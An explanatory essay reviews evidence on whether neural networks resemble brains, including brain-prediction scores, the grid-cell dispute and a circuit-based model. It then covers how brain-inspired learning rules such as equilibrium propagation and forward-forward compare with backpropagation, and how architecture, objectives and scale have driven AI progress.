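Researchers can also compare a whole network with a brain, rather than single units with neurons. They show both the same pictures or sentences and test how well the network's activity predicts the brain's. Some networks predict brain activity so well that people have taken them as working models of parts of the brain. But good prediction is weak evidence of a shared learning algorithm, because very different networks can predict brain activity equally well.

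### How a brain-prediction score works

The usual method has four steps:

1. Show a set of images or sentences to an animal or a person and record the brain's response, with electrodes or a scanner.
2. Run the same items through a trained network, with its weights fixed, and record the activity of its units.
3. For each recording site, use most of the items to find the weighted sum of unit activities that best matches the recordings. This is called a linear map.
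4. Use the map to predict the responses to the remaining items, and compare the predictions with what the brain did.

Brains respond slightly differently each time they see the same thing, so no model can predict every response. Researchers therefore often divide a model's score by a "noise ceiling", an estimate of the best score any model could get.

Because the test uses a linear map, two networks whose units respond to different things can predict a neuron equally well. Suppose a neuron's response to a picture is 3x + y, where x is how round the object is and y is how red it is. If one network has a unit for x and a unit for y, the map predicts the neuron perfectly by giving them weights of 3 and 1. If another network has units for x + y and x − y, weights of 2 and 1 also predict it perfectly, because 2(x + y) + (x − y) = 3x + y.

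A high score means that the network represents much the same information as the brain region, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This is an achievement, because a picture's pixels contain all the information in it, yet a weighted sum of them predicts the responses of higher visual areas poorly. But the score doesn't depend on how either system computes that information, or how it learned to.

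### The founding results in vision and language

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared thousands of small convolutional networks with recordings from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, chairs and other objects against unrelated backgrounds. Networks that recognised the objects better also tended to predict the neural responses better.

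The team then searched for a network that recognised objects as well as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in IT, about twice as much as the best earlier model, although the team hadn't used any brain recordings to build it. Its middle layers predicted V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input. A hypothetical model given only the correct category of each image predicted IT less well, so the match was not only a result of both systems getting the answer right.

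The researchers compared thousands of networks without using backpropagation. They drew the weights at random within set limits and varied 57 settings, such as the number of layers and how much of the image each unit covered. The results were evidence that architecture and objective matter, but they couldn't show how the visual cortex learns.

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 43 language models and three sets of recordings from people who were reading or listening. The best model, a version of GPT-2, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on two datasets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories. But the ceilings were low, with correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.82 for recordings from monkey IT. Even on the most reliable dataset, a perfect score meant accounting for about a tenth of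 the variation in the measurements.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, whereas skill at other tasks, such as judging grammar, was unrelated to those scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation, that predicting words leads a network to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. A brain could have learned the same features while pursuing a different objective.

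Some of the match also existed before the network had learned anything, although the researchers still had to fit the linear map. With random weights, the same version of GPT-2 averaged about 51% across the three datasets, while random features without its architecture scored below 15%.

### Do better networks still fit brains better?

For several years, networks that did better on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, also did better at predicting activity in IT. But in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the most accurate networks predicted IT activity worse than some less accurate ones. The recordings also showed which part of each picture the neurons responded to. IT neurons responded strongly to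 faces and objects, while the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks often responded to the background.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained around half of the variation in inferior temporal cortex (IT) activity. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, predicted IT activity no better than a small network from 2019.

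In a more controlled study, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) found a plateau rather than a decline. They trained over 600 networks themselves, varying size and data separately, and the match with brain recordings levelled off at a score of about 0.48. Linsley and colleagues had compared published networks that differed in many ways at once, so the decline they saw may come from newer training methods and data rather than from higher accuracy.

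Gokce and Schrimpf also compared the networks' mistakes with those of primates, and found that they kept getting more similar with scale. Their fitted curve approaches a perfect score, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times more computation. Even a perfect score would only mean that the networks confuse the same objects as primates, and they could do so for different reasons.

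Linsley and colleagues partly restored the match with IT. In an online game, people had marked the parts of pictures that they found useful for recognising objects. The researchers trained six networks to recognise objects while relying on those parts, and these networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. The improvement came from a different objective and extra data, while the networks still used familiar architectures and ordinary gradient descent. However, no infant learns to see from maps of what other people find important, so this doesn't explain how brains come to use those features.

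### Why very different networks score alike

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (*Only Brains Align with Brains*, 2026) tested how well 47 vision networks matched brain scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. The top scorers included convolutional networks and transformers. Some had learned to match pictures with captions, some to fill in missing parts of videos, and one to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. For most brain regions, several were practically tied.

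One reason is the linear map, which removes many of the differences between networks before they are scored. Another is that natural scenes contain strong regularities, such as edges and textures, which almost any good visual system will learn to represent. Höfling and colleagues think a moderate score may mostly reflect these general features, which many different methods can build on.

With the linear method, the best networks predicted one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain did, or better. A network can do better because scans of a single brain are noisy, unlike a network's activity. So the test can no longer distinguish the best networks from a real brain, even if they work quite differently.

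Höfling and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, predicts activity in the same area of another person's brain well and in more distant areas less well. A network layer that resembles this area should show the same pattern of predictions across the brain. No network matched the pattern as closely as brains match one another, and several of the networks that scored highest on the ordinary test did badly on this one.

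Two networks with the same architecture, objective, training data and outputs can have very different brain scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to change a trained network's weights while keeping its outputs the same. These changes could raise or lower the network's match with IT by as much as switching to a different architecture would.

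In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of four human visual areas. Neuroscientists usually describe these areas as a hierarchy, in which each builds on the one before, and networks trained on visual tasks tend to show the same order from layer to layer. St-Yves and colleagues found that a network could accurately predict activity in these areas without this hierarchy.

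These comparisons tell us even less about learning algorithms. Researchers trained almost all the recent networks by gradient descent with backpropagation, so they varied the architecture, objective and data but kept the algorithm much the same. A network that learned the same features by another method would get the same score. To test whether a brain uses a particular algorithm, researchers need to observe learning as it happens, as the MIT team did with dendrites in mice.

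### Cats with elephant skin

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argue that prediction scores miss failures that controlled psychological experiments reveal. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and fur appear together, so a network that relies on fur can recognise most cats, and may even predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Psychologists separate such clues, for example by filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. Most people still see a cat, but standard networks trained on photographs often label the image an elephant.

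Linsley, Feng and Serre report similar differences. Visual illusions remain hard to reproduce in networks without special measures, and some networks recognise objects partly from watermarks and backgrounds. In an earlier study by Ullman and colleagues, cropping a few pixels from a small image could suddenly make it unrecognisable to people, but networks' recognition showed no such sharp drop.

Defenders of the networks published replies alongside Bowers and colleagues' article. DiCarlo and colleagues complained that the critics offered no better model. They planned to add more comparisons with human behaviour to Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they match brains. Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a network that mistakes a cat for an elephant is a wrong hypothesis,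 and researchers should try another.

This is a fair defence of using networks to study the brain, and the networks that learned from people's markings support it. But one network's high score doesn't confirm that brains work like neural networks, any more than one network's failure refutes neural networks in general.

### Do language models pass stricter tests?

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) reanalysed three sets of brain recordings with much stricter controls. One control shifted the network's activity in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. If the shifted activity predicts the brain recordings just as well, the match probably comes from slow changes in both signals rather than from language. None of the comparisons passed all the tests, and the controls could explain every apparent match.

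This preprint is weaker evidence than it seems. Predicted and recorded activity correlated positively in only 35 of its 414 basic comparisons, so the analysis barely reproduced the effect it was meant to explain. The preprint shows that a lenient test can easily produce a match, but not that the stronger matches in other studies are illusory.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared language models with similar networks trained on protein data and concluded that the match with brain activity depends on human language. But it also found that information about each word's position was a key part of the match, and a network can represent word position without understanding the sentence.

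*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to match brain activity less closely. Their language skills then seemed to get worse, though in one comparison the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Training models to match brain activity more closely significantly improved their language skills. These results suggest that the features brains and language models share are useful for language, but the two could have acquired those features through different learning methods.

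### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that become active when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced points, which form a pattern of triangles or hexagons across the floor. Several teams trained networks in path integration, which means tracking position by adding up one's own movements. When units in these networks developed grid patterns, the task alone seemed to explain why brains have grid cells.

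Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained many such networks and found that the grids depended on choices that the modellers had built in. One such choice is the shape of the artificial place-cell signals that a network learns to predict. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about grid cells, and *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describe how much the results varied:

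| Network | What developed |
|---|---|
| Standard networks with memory, trained in path integration | Grids and bands, but the grids were often square |
| A large reinforcement learning model with units randomly switched off during training | Rough grids, which critics compared to smoothed random noise |
| A model with separate groups of units built in | Groups of hexagonal grid cells |
| A network trained to predict place cells with a particular response shape | One group of hexagonal grid cells with matching orientations |
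| A network without memory, trained to find its way by sight | Hexagonal grids when it learned in small, limited steps, and square ones when it learned faster |

The last result counts against the idea that the task explains the pattern. The network developed grids even though it had no memory to add up its movements, and the size of its learning steps affected the grids' shape.

Supporters replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the variation isn't arbitrary, because hexagonal grids appear in the settings where existing mathematical theory predicts them and not in others. The 2026 review partly supports them. It explains that the need to represent positions efficiently can produce hexagonal grids by itself, but that the grids line up with one another only when the network also has to do path integration.

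If the supporters are right, the modellers' choices are hypotheses about the brain that experimenters can check, for instance by measuring whether real place cells have the assumed response shape. But it would also mean that path integration alone doesn't explain grid cells. A modeller who already knows what a grid cell looks like can keep adjusting a network until one appears, so the match is convincing only if independent evidence supports the settings.

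### A model built from circuits

A team from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook University built a model, published in *Nature Communications*, from small circuits like those in real brains, instead of training a generic network and then looking for a match. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* (January 2026) describes four parts: a cortex, a brainstem, a striatum and a group of neurons that release the chemical acetylcholine. In the model's cortex, for example, excitatory neurons compete by activating inhibitory neurons that silence other excitatory neurons.

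The model learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories. At first, bursts of acetylcholine made it try different answers. As it learned, connections in the cortex and striatum grew stronger and suppressed the bursts, and its choices became more consistent. Engineers use the same strategy in reinforcement learning by making a program act partly at random early in training and less so later.

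The researchers didn't train the model on any animal data, but it learned about as well as lab animals had on the same task, with almost the same erratic progress. The model's cortex and striatum also became more synchronised during learning, as the animals' had. This is more relevant to learning algorithms than an ordinary brain score because it compares how performance and brain activity change during learning.

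About 20% of the model's neurons were active in a way that predicted mistakes. The team first dismissed this as a quirk, but when they went back to their animal recordings, they found similar neurons that nobody had noticed. They hadn't fitted the model to produce this result, so it is better evidence than a weighted sum chosen to match the recordings.

The evidence is still limited. The task had only two categories, so guessing would be right about half the time, and quite different learning methods could produce similar progress. The team had also revised its designs to satisfy known constraints on real brains, including how rhythms synchronise neurons, so some of the resemblance was built in. Several of the researchers have founded a company to develop medical uses for such models. They have since added more brain regions and chemicals so that the model can handle more kinds of task. Those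 tasks would better test whether its circuits explain how animals learn, especially if the team also trained an ordinary network on them and compared its progress with the animals'.

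## Do learning rules modelled on the brain train machines as well as backpropagation does?

A learning rule can fit what neuroscientists know about synapses and still train a network poorly. To test a rule, researchers keep the task and the network fixed, change only the rule, and compare accuracy and the amount of data and computation used. These tests can show whether another rule would train present networks better than backpropagation does, but they can't prove that general intelligence needs a brain-like rule, because none of the networks tested comes near general intelligence.

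### The ImageNet result of 2018

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, gave brain-inspired learning rules their first hard test. Earlier work had rarely gone beyond MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They tested the rules on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

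They tested feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, and difference target propagation, which gives neurons target activities. Difference target propagation usually still relies on backpropagation near the output, so they added a simplified version that doesn't. They also left the shared weights of a convolutional network out of most of their networks, because neurons have no known way to copy one another's synapses.

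| Learning method on ImageNet | First guess wrong | Right answer not in top five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation with shared weights | 63.9% | 40.2% |
| Backpropagation | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Difference target propagation (better of two versions) | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Simplified difference target propagation | 99.3% | 97.2% |

Random guessing would give error rates of 99.9% and 99.5%, so the networks trained with target propagation had learned almost nothing. Yet some versions of both methods had come close to backpropagation on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, so good results on small images did not reliably predict good results on large ones.

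The comparison was fair in one respect, because the team had looked for network layouts that suited target propagation and searched for good settings separately for each rule. But Bartunov and colleagues warned against dismissing these methods, because engineers had spent years finding layouts, starting weights and optimisers that work with backpropagation, and nobody had done the same for the alternatives. Later that year, Qianli Liao, Tomaso Poggio and two colleagues argued for more optimism in *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018).

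### Deeper networks and larger pictures

Predictive coding had trouble training deep networks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) traced this to two problems. First, signals fade or explode as they pass through the layers. If every layer shrinks a signal by a tenth, about a millionth of it remains after 128 layers, and if every layer enlarges it by a tenth, it grows roughly 200,000 times. Second, the network's activity takes longer to settle as layers are added, because the best pattern of activity lies at the bottom of something like a long, narrow valley, where small steps make slow progress.

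Innocenti and colleagues fixed only the first problem, by scaling each layer's signals according to the network's width and depth. This let them train networks of up to 128 layers, with accuracy they describe as competitive. They tested the networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. Much shallower networks do well on both, so the experiment shows that predictive coding can train very deep networks, but not that it can use the extra depth to improve results.

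Equilibrium propagation has since come close to backpropagation on ImageNet. The network settles into a stable state, then settles again while a small nudge pushes its output towards the right answer. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states. In the earlier chain of two weights, backpropagation changes the weights in proportion to 2 and 0.5. A predictive coding version of the chain with a nudge of strength 0.01 gives 1.90 and 0.49. Averaging these values with those from an equal nudge away from the answer gives 2.005 and 0.499.

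Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used this two-sided nudge to train a ten-layer convolutional network in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. The network's first guess was wrong for 33.8% of the test pictures, compared with 32.4% when the same network was trained with backpropagation. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 13.2% of the pictures, compared with 12.2%. Both gaps are under 2 points, whereas feedback alignment in 2018 trailed backpropagation by 22 and 33 points respectively.

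The network used the same weights at every position in the image, which Bartunov and colleagues had mostly avoided, so part of the improvement since 2018 comes from an easier and less brain-like architecture. Equilibrium propagation also needs more computation than backpropagation on an ordinary processor. In the team's smaller tests, it worked best with about as many settling steps as layers, and the two-sided method has to settle twice.

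Equilibrium propagation gives the same gradient as backpropagation in the limit where the nudge to the network's outputs shrinks to zero. Its success shows that a network can obtain this gradient by settling into equilibrium, without a separate backward calculation, but not that changing the weights in some other direction would work equally well.

In the same experiments, on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the training objective affected accuracy much more than the learning method did. Kerjan and colleagues compared an objective that penalised squared errors with one that penalised the network for giving the right category a low probability. Switching from the first to the second cut the share of wrong first guesses from about 71% to 60% with either learning method. Switching learning methods changed that share by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

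### Learning without a backward pass

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm trains a network without a backward pass, so no layer needs error signals from the layers after it. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples, such as a picture with its correct label, and weakly to false ones, such as the same picture with a wrong label.

*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (July 2025) reported almost no accuracy gap with backpropagation on MNIST, but a gap of 10–20 points on CIFAR-10. Newer variants do better. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 70.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (100 categories), against 70.2% for backpropagation. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 49.9% on Tiny ImageNet (200 categories), against 61.8% for backpropagation.

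Full ImageNet is still much harder. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) lists a variant that reached 25.7% accuracy on it when trained from scratch. Kerjan and colleagues' backpropagation network reached about 68% with fewer layers, but the two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

Local learning rules may trail backpropagation partly because they benefit less from extra layers. *The Price of Locality* (2026) tested many local rules on CIFAR-10, using the same three convolutional networks and the same number of passes through the data for each. A forward-forward variant called Distance-Forward scored about 75% at every depth. Forward Projection, which relies on random features, fell from 59.0% in the shallowest network to 54.7% in the deepest. When each layer is trained on its own objective, an early layer doesn't receive the information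 backpropagation would provide about which features are useful to later layers.

### Evolution strategies in language models

Evolution strategies make do with even less information. The program makes many copies of a model, changes all the weights of each copy slightly at random, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the rule:

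new weights = old weights + α × average of (normalised reward × random change)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose one copy raises a weight by one unit and scores 1 above average, while another lowers it by one unit and scores 1 below. The average of change times relative score is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1))/2 = 1, so the weight rises by α. With billions of weights, most of each random change is irrelevant to the score, and researchers long assumed that the useful part would be too hard to find.

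Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that backpropagation isn't necessary, at least to further train a model that already works. They adjusted every weight in language models with billions of weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes the results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including mathematical reasoning.

This is a surprising success for a method that gives all the weights one score, much as the dopamine broadcast does. But the models had already learned language through backpropagation, and Qiu and colleagues changed only the last stage of training. At that stage the rival method, which uses backpropagation, also starts from a reward, and a reward gives it less information than every word of a text would. Evolution strategies may be good at improving skills a model almost has and hopeless at creating new ones. They also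 aren't a theory of the brain, since an animal can't try out thousands of copies of itself on the same problem.

### The MIT circuit that wires itself

Most brain-inspired rules assume that the pathways for carrying errors already exist. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, asked how such pathways could form. PNAS published the study on 9 October 2026, according to a Czech press report by Dvořák.

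The circuit has two streams of neurons. One turns a picture into an answer, and the other carries the error back. The four sets of connections, within each stream and between the two, start with random strengths and change by one kind of rule, which multiplies the activity arriving at a synapse by a signal that other synapses deliver to the same neuron. Unused connections slowly weaken.

The team tested the circuit on seven sets of small images, including digits, clothes, chest X-rays and slides of tissue. It beat backpropagation on six of them and lost by 0.05 points on the X-rays. The following table gives accuracy on three:

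| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 50.4% | 98.4% | 73.3% |
| Feedback alignment | 47.9% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
| Self-assembling circuit | 51.9% | 98.9% | 73.2% |

These are good results for a rule with so little built in, but the margins are small and the networks were weak, plain ones in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Kerjan and colleagues' convolutional network got about 92% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation. The two teams used different training methods, but the gap of roughly 40 points between architectures still makes the 1.5 points between learning rules look minor.

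The new circuit also has more settings to tune, including a learning rate for each of its four sets of connections. It worked best when the feedback stream had about five to eight times as many connections as the forward stream. When only the forward weights could change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40%, no better than that of a network without nonlinear steps. Accuracy rose to roughly 46% when one of the sets of connections between the streams could also learn.

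Liao and colleagues prove that the two sets of connections between the streams come to mirror each other if they learn at the same rate. The circuit then approximately follows backpropagation's gradient, provided the whole feedback pathway also lines up with the forward one. They usually saw the pathways line up but couldn't prove that this would happen. *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2026), a commentary on the study, makes the same distinction. Training broke down in one run when the network had four hidden layers instead of three, with the same settings. Retuning the learning rates can often prevent this.

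The networks in the image tests started with more order than Dvořák suggests in describing randomly connected units that rearranged themselves until they could classify images. The researchers supplied the layers, the two streams and the error signal, and only the connections were random. In related work, they did begin with a random pool of neurons and fixed only the place where the error enters. An evolutionary process then added and removed connections over many generations, keeping the circuits that performed best. Their examples include four-neuron circuits that learned to fit a straight line, and pools of 100 neurons.

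### Four different aims

Researchers have different aims in seeking alternatives to backpropagation, and a method can achieve one of these aims without advancing the others.

| Aim | Suitable measurement | Result that can be mistaken for success |
|---|---|---|
| Lower energy use | Energy needed to reach a given accuracy | The method skips the backward pass |
| Suitability for new chips | Performance of a working chip of useful size | The method works in a simulation |
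| Learning while in use | New skills gained without loss of old ones | The system changes its plan |
| Greater ability | Tasks that the same network can't learn by backpropagation | The method matches backpropagation |

*Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that forward-forward matched backpropagation's accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but took 4 to 13 times as long and used 3 to 10 times the energy, because it learned so slowly. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) found that forward-forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times the energy for slightly lower accuracy, but that a different forward-only method saved energy. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a version of forward-forward whose neurons can only switch on or off, at random, may cut energy use by a factor of 10 to 100, with some loss of accuracy.

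Equilibrium propagation appeals mainly to chip designers, because an electrical circuit can settle into a stable state by itself. All three members of Kerjan's team work at the company Rain AI. Other groups have built physical versions from resistors and other components, but only at very small scales. The ImageNet network ran on ordinary graphics processors, and Kerjan's team says it is unclear whether a chip could run predictive coding efficiently.

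A planning model from Graz University of Technology, Tsinghua University and Italy's National Research Council was designed with several of these aims. Yukun Yang, Wolfgang Maass and their colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* describes the model's three tasks: navigating a two-dimensional space, navigating an abstract space with more dimensions, and building and taking apart a silhouette made of blocks.

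The model learns a cognitive map, in which the direction from one state to another indicates which actions lead towards a goal. It generates possible next steps partly at random, takes one that points towards the goal, and repeats from there. The randomness gives it alternatives when a route fails, and reusable parts let it handle silhouettes it hasn't seen before.

Yang says that the model can respond to new situations without retraining. This is a useful gain in planning rather than learning, much as a car's navigation system can find a new route after a wrong turn without learning anything about roads. Columbus Post reports that the model also learns locally, and quotes Maass as expecting such methods to be easy to put on energy-saving chips. His group is working with Intel engineers to do this. The often-quoted figure of 20 watts is the brain's power consumption, not the model's. We can't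 tell from the model's three tasks whether its learning rule is better than backpropagation, because its whole design differs from that of an ordinary network.

### Is backpropagation the better algorithm?

Since 2023, Hinton has suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He argues that LLMs know far more facts than any one person, although they have perhaps a hundredth as many connections. But LLMs have also read vastly more than any person could, so comparing them with people can't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from the effect of the amount of reading. Backpropagation might be better at packing a great deal of data into few connections, and the brain's method better at learning from little data with many connections.

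The experiments give Hinton some support. The rules that have come closest to matching backpropagation's performance on hard tasks mostly approximate its gradient, and rules that give each layer less information tend to fall behind as the images get harder to classify. Forward-forward's result on CIFAR-100 is an exception, though it is unclear whether it would extend to full ImageNet.

Lack of tuning also explains part of the old gap. Predictive coding struggled to train deep networks until a change in how it scaled its signals allowed it to train 128 layers. For equilibrium propagation, Kerjan and colleagues found that different ways of disturbing the output worked about equally well on CIFAR-100 but very differently on the shrunken ImageNet pictures, so researchers who tested only on CIFAR-100 could have chosen a bad version without noticing. Both explanations can be true, since following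 the gradient may be the best way to learn while tuning determines how closely a local rule can follow it.

Hardware is a separate matter. Graphics processors suit backpropagation, and slow training leaves researchers with fewer chances to improve a rival method. But a processor's speed doesn't change what a rule learns from a fixed number of examples with fixed settings. A comparison that separates the explanations could therefore work like this:

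1. Choose several tasks of increasing difficulty, with the same data and objective for every rule.
2. Run each rule in networks designed for backpropagation and in networks designed for its rivals.
3. Give every rule the same number of trial runs for finding good settings, including starting weights and ways of scaling signals.
4. Record accuracy against the number of examples, the number of calculations, and the time and energy used.
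5. Repeat with larger networks, and on specialised chips where they exist.

If tuning is the cause, the gap in accuracy should shrink as each rule gets more trial runs and a network that suits it. If hardware is the cause, the rules should learn equally well from the same examples but differ in the time and energy they use, and a suitable chip should remove that difference. If backpropagation is the better algorithm, the brain-like rules should still need more examples even with good tuning and suitable networks and chips, or stop improving sooner as networks grow.

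*The Price of Locality* has part of this design. It used the same networks and equal numbers of passes through the data for each method, but each method kept its own way of scaling signals and reading out answers. Training a language model from scratch would be the most informative task, because backpropagation has achieved the most there. The experiments with predictive coding, equilibrium propagation, forward-forward and the MIT circuit all used images, and Qiu and colleagues started with pretrained language models.

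## What has made artificial systems more capable: learning rules, architecture, objectives or scale?

Since 1986, AI researchers have mostly kept backpropagation and changed almost everything around it, whereas researchers who test a rival learning rule keep the network fixed and change the rule. The field's history is therefore evidence about the other ingredients, namely architecture, objectives and experience. In practice, engineers increase experience and computing power together and call both "scale".

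### Forty years of steps, sorted by ingredient

| Year | Step | Main ingredient | Link to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularise backpropagation | Learning rule | The networks descend from simplified neurons, but the method comes from calculus |
| 1989 | LeCun and colleagues train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits | Architecture | Strong, through recordings from the visual cortex of cats |
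| 1997 | The LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it | Architecture | Weak |
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest using over a million labelled photographs and two graphics processors | Scale | Weak |
| 2014 | Adam, a method that gives each weight its own step size | Learning rule | None |
| 2017 | The transformer | Architecture | Weak |
| 2018–2020 | GPT models learn to predict the next word of ever larger collections of text | Objective and scale | Weak |
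| 2022 | Developers learn to balance the size of a model against the amount of text | Scale | None |
| 2024 onwards | Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | Objective | Learning from reward goes back to animal psychology |

Only backpropagation and Adam changed the learning rule, and Adam still uses gradients from backpropagation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one component at a time. Changing the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, altered the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

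The learning rule could still matter. A component that stays the same can't explain why newer systems do better than older ones, but it may limit all of them.

Some of the steps belong under two headings. Next-word prediction is an objective, but much of its value came from the scale it allowed, because nobody has to label the text. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a language model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This objective differs from next-word prediction, but backpropagation still computes how each weight should change.

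### Testing the bitter lesson

Sutton drew his "bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first, but these programs eventually lost to general methods, mainly search and learning, that could use ever cheaper computing power. In chess, for example, programs that searched deeply beat programs that relied on human knowledge.

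If the lesson applies to architecture, a network's built-in assumptions should matter less as data and computing power grow. Researchers have tested this on images by training different architectures with the same kind of learning algorithm. A convolutional network has a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), vision transformers beat ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, by a significant margin when the models and datasets were large.

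A plain multilayer network has even fewer assumptions built in. It would learn equally well if the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same way, because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. *Scaling MLPs* (2023) reports that such networks do surprisingly well on images when they are large and have many examples. But they needed more data because they lacked built-in preferences. The best use of a fixed amount of computation was to devote more of it to extra examples than earlier work on other architectures had recommended.

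Later results cast doubt on the transformer's advantage on images. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes an updated convolutional network that competed well with the best vision transformers. Researchers had already studied many of its design choices separately but had not combined them all. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, with computing budgets that varied by a factor of 275. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers with similar budgets, and the best one classified 90.4% of ImageNet images correctly.

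For recognising objects in photographs, the amount of computing mattered more than the choice between convolution and the transformer. This supports Sutton's argument and suggests that finding one exact architecture was not the hard part of this task, although results for language differed.

### What "three times a year" means

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates from data on 230 models that, because of better methods, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three.

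If methods improve threefold each year, a model that takes 900 days to train to a certain level would take 300 days on the same machine a year later and 100 days the year after that. Over roughly a decade, the gains Ho and colleagues report multiply to a factor of about 22,000. These are reductions in the computation needed to do the same thing, so they can't show directly whether a method makes new abilities possible.

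The estimate is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers who made the estimate, gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year after a data update. A second estimate, from December 2025, was 6 times a year, with ranges from 2 to 50 across model families. The essay's own best guess is 10 times a year.

The ranges are this wide because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old and new models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, a fivefold gain in a month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

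### One large change and many small ones

If methods improve this quickly, researchers must be either making useful discoveries steadily or still benefiting from a few big ones. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a sevenfold saving, about 20% of all the progress by their estimate. Savings multiply, so they calculated this share using logarithms: log 7 / log 20,000 ≈ 0.2.

Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with a much larger share of the improvement. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, all tiny by current standards, and compared how quickly each improved with more computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. But a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same distance behind a modern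 one at every size.

They then extended these trends to about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, their estimate of the computation behind a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Saving at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

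Together these savings multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year.

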